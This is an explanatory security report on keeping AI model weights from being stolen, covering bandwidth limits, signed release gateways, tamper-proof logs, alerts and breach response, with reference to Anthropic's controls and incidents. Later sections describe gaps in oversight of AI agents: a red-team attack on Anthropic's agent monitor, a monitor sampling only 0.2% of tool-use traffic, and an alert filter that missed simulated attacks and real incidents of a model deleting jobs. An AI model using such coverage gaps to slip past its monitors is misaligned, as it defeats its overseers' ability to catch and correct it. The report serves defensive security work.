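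The company can make U smaller by compressing answers before they leave, and then lower the limit. Images and video are a bigger problem because they are much larger than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests physically separating the servers that hold the language model from the place where the final output is put together, so that those servers send out only what the language model produces.

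*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends fixed formats and quotas for all outbound channels. It also proposes allowing outbound messages only in reply to incoming requests. An intruder would then need someone outside to send those requests, so the paper combines this rule with user identity checks and traffic monitoring.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* has the strictest version of these ideas. It puts weights in isolated enclaves and physically limits the bandwidth out of them. Its section *Prevent Exfiltration* calls for hardware that enforces the limit even if nobody detects an attempted theft. The section warns that this works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and it suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers to save bandwidth.

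Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a hand-carried disk. According to the standard, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, since the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The standard lists this problem as an open question.

### How a release check works

A company that distributes models can't block all large transfers. It might, for example, need to deliver the adapter for a model it tuned for a hospital. It can send these transfers through a single gateway that checks for an approval, so that no job has to send files outside the company directly.

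1. The job writes the adapter to a holding area and has no further part in the release.
2. Two people with authority to release models check what the file is and sign an approval A = (h, D, T), where h is the file's hash, D the hospital's storage address and T the time at which the approval expires.
3. The gateway makes its own copy of the file, computes the hash and verifies the signatures.
4. If the hash is h, the destination is D and the time is before T, the gateway sends that copy and records the release.

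The gateway makes its own copy so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the transfer. If a hijacked job puts the base model in the holding area under the adapter's name, the file's hash won't match the approved one. Converting a model to another format also changes the hash, so the new file needs a new approval. This can be a nuisance, but an intruder might alter a file during conversion.

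Approvers need to know what they are signing. Approving a compressed package approves everything inside it, so a check like this would not have stopped the leak of Claude Code's source map if the approvers had signed without looking at the contents. The gateway can unpack the file and show them a list of its contents, with anything new since the last release at the top. The signing keys should be on devices that build jobs can't access and that the CI service's administrators don't control.

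A release check and a volume limit have to be designed together. Under a limit of 1 GB per day, an approved 140 GB model would take 140 days to deliver. If the gateway has no faster connection of its own, engineers will raise the limit for everyone on the day of a release, and they may forget to lower it.

The check works only for files. Nobody can approve every answer a model gives to users or every score an evaluation job produces, so this traffic needs fixed formats and a low limit.

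### What AI companies say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company added, including "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic considered these limits more experimental than the other controls. It expected to lower them over time until even an intruder who had broken into much of its network could hardly copy the weights without being noticed. Introducing the limits also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

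The bandwidth limits were still in place in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic lists them among ten notable controls and says they make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that the August edition lists the same ten controls, but that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps. Neither the May 2025 nor the February 2026 description gives a figure for the limits, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take.

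Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. A year later, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, 2026, it had prototyped its main workflows under network isolation, mostly to measure how much the isolation would slow people down. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

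In 2024 and after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI described restrictions on where data may go, but it did not say whether it also limits how much may leave. Google's account of BAB covers which programs may start, not what they may send out.

These descriptions all come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and that it regularly hires people to attack its systems. It also has certificates such as ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. Measuring how long an intruder would need to copy a model out requires an actual attempt, which a certificate or design review doesn't include. The NIST control that *Prevent Exfiltration* builds on requires such attempts at regular intervals.

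Monitoring AI agents is a related control. According to ai.rud.is, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

The misconfigured test environment that let Claude models reach three outside organizations was an unplanned test of Anthropic's network rules. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the first incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents are weak evidence about the bandwidth limits, which protect a different environment, but they show that a connection can stay open for months while everyone believes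 it is closed. For some of its infrastructure, Anthropic uses automatic tests that can catch this kind of error, for example by checking that two machines meant to be isolated from each other cannot communicate.

Anthropic also says that ASL-3 is not meant to stop some attackers, including states that target the company specifically and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Engineers who run conversion and fine-tuning jobs would often be such insiders. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier AI developer can currently stop attackers of this caliber.

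### Logs that a job cannot delete

The attackers behind wfx-loot and the October release of LiteLLM deleted the records of the jobs they had used. A company can prevent this by having runners send each log entry immediately to a separate account, where a job can add entries but can't change or delete them. The CI service's administrators should not be able to delete these entries either, because the LiteLLM attacker had an owner's permissions.

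The log should show who or what started each job, the exact commit of its workflow, the runner and the credentials it received. But a hijacked job can send false entries about itself, so the model store should keep its own record of each file it hands out, and the boundary should record the destination and size of each transfer. An investigator can then compare the three records. If the store sent a job 140 GB and the job reported reading 2 GB, someone may have tampered with the job.

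Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is describes an eleven-month gap in which Anthropic's data-labeling contractors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged. Logging should not depend on the control it records, and a company should raise an alarm when expected entries stop arriving.

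Logs also have to be kept long enough to trace thefts discovered months later. Gheist's attackers used tokens in September that others had stolen in March, so a victim that kept its logs for only 90 days could no longer see how it had lost the tokens. Since jobs sometimes print secrets, the logs also need masking and restricted access, or attackers can steal the secrets from them.

Complete records take time to build, even at a large company. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. It plans to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people and models.

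### Which events should raise an alert

Build jobs are repetitive, so unusual behavior is easier to spot in them than on an employee's laptop. For example, a job that converts one model reads that model once and writes one copy. Most unusual events still have an innocent explanation.

| Event | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A workflow appears or changes without review | Someone planted it from a stolen account | An engineer skipped a step |
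| A job reads a model or adapter for the first time | A hijacked job is looking for files | A new project has started |
| A job reads far more data than its model contains | It is collecting several models | It restarted after a crash |
| A cloud trust setting changes | An intruder is preparing to return | An administrator made a planned change |
| A job tries to contact an unlisted address | A dependency contains hostile code | A package has a new download server |
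| Someone uses a decoy credential | An intruder is trying out stolen secrets | Almost none |

A decoy credential looks real but gives no access, and no legitimate job uses it. Anthropic uses decoys of this general kind, known as honeypots. Decoy credentials work well against malware that collects every secret it can find, because the thief can't easily tell which are fake.

A company can check all of these events, since each involves only a few facts per job. Reading everything an AI agent does takes much more work, so companies often check a sample. ai.rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors covers 0.2% of certain internal traffic in which models use tools. If the sample is random, the chance that it includes at least one of n harmful actions is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, or about 18% for 100 harmful actions. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had expanded its monitoring to most other internal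 use of agents built on its frontier models.

People also miss alerts when there are too many to read. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, Anthropic describes a second filter that discards 95% of the first monitor's alerts and passes about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. When Anthropic mixed five transcripts of simulated attacks into a day's traffic, the filter passed on four. It also discarded alerts about two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs. Alerts about reads from the model store are better sent straight to a person, since there should be few of them.

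An alert helps only if staff can act before the file is gone. If they take an hour to respond, a thief can send 450 GB at 1 Gbit/s, but only about 42 MB under a limit of 1 GB per day, applied evenly. A volume limit therefore reduces how much a thief can take during a slow response, though 42 MB is still enough for the source code in the table.

### What to do first after a breach

The order of the response matters because some steps undo others if a company takes them too early.

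1. Cut the affected jobs' outbound connections and stop the jobs, but keep their machines and disks for the investigation.
2. Cancel the secrets those jobs could access and end any open sessions, starting with credentials for the model store and for signing or publishing software.
3. From a machine the intruder never had access to, look for added keys, altered trust settings, planted workflows and unknown runners, and remove them.
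4. Create new runners from a clean image, empty the caches and rebuild any software made since the intruder got in.
5. Issue new secrets.
6. Use the logs to work out which files left, and tell the customers and suppliers concerned.

Canceling a secret and issuing a new one are separate steps. The old secret should stop working within minutes, because thieves may test it within half an hour. But if the new one arrives while hostile code is still on the runner, the intruder gets that too. Builds stop between the two steps. Companies that can't accept this tend to replace secrets first and investigate later, and they should expect to replace them twice. Runners that delete themselves after each job can destroy the evidence, so the company needs a way to suspend that deletion.

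Even a second replacement may not end the intruder's access. After wfx-loot, an altered trust policy still let the attackers into a cloud account without any of the victim's secrets. An open session may also continue after a password change. Anthropic makes privileged cloud identities sign in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session lasts, but this does not help if the intruder can sign in again through an altered policy. Software that the intruder changed before the breach was discovered may also still be running on machines that hold weights.

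Even a fast response can come weeks after a breach begins. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic found out through an outside tip. Nobody took model weights. The key let the contractors use models, which Anthropic could stop by shutting off their access.

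### Weights that have already left

A company can't disable a model file after it has been copied. Deleting the key permanently protects the stolen copy if the thief took only an encrypted one, but it doesn't help if the thief copied the weights from a running program's memory, because those weights are unencrypted.

The company can still limit some of the damage. If an adapter's training examples contained passwords or customer records, the company can change the passwords and warn the customers. It may also have to change the model it still offers, because a thief with the weights can search for ways around the safeguards for as long as they like, and some of these may also work on that model.

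Logs often show that an intruder could read the weights, but not whether the weights were sent out. It is safer to assume they were if the intruder had both access to them and a way to send them out for long enough to transfer them. If a volume limit was working, the company can calculate how long that transfer would take. At 1 GB per day, an intruder could have sent out about 2% of the 140 GB model in three days, but could have sent out the whole adapter almost 18 times.
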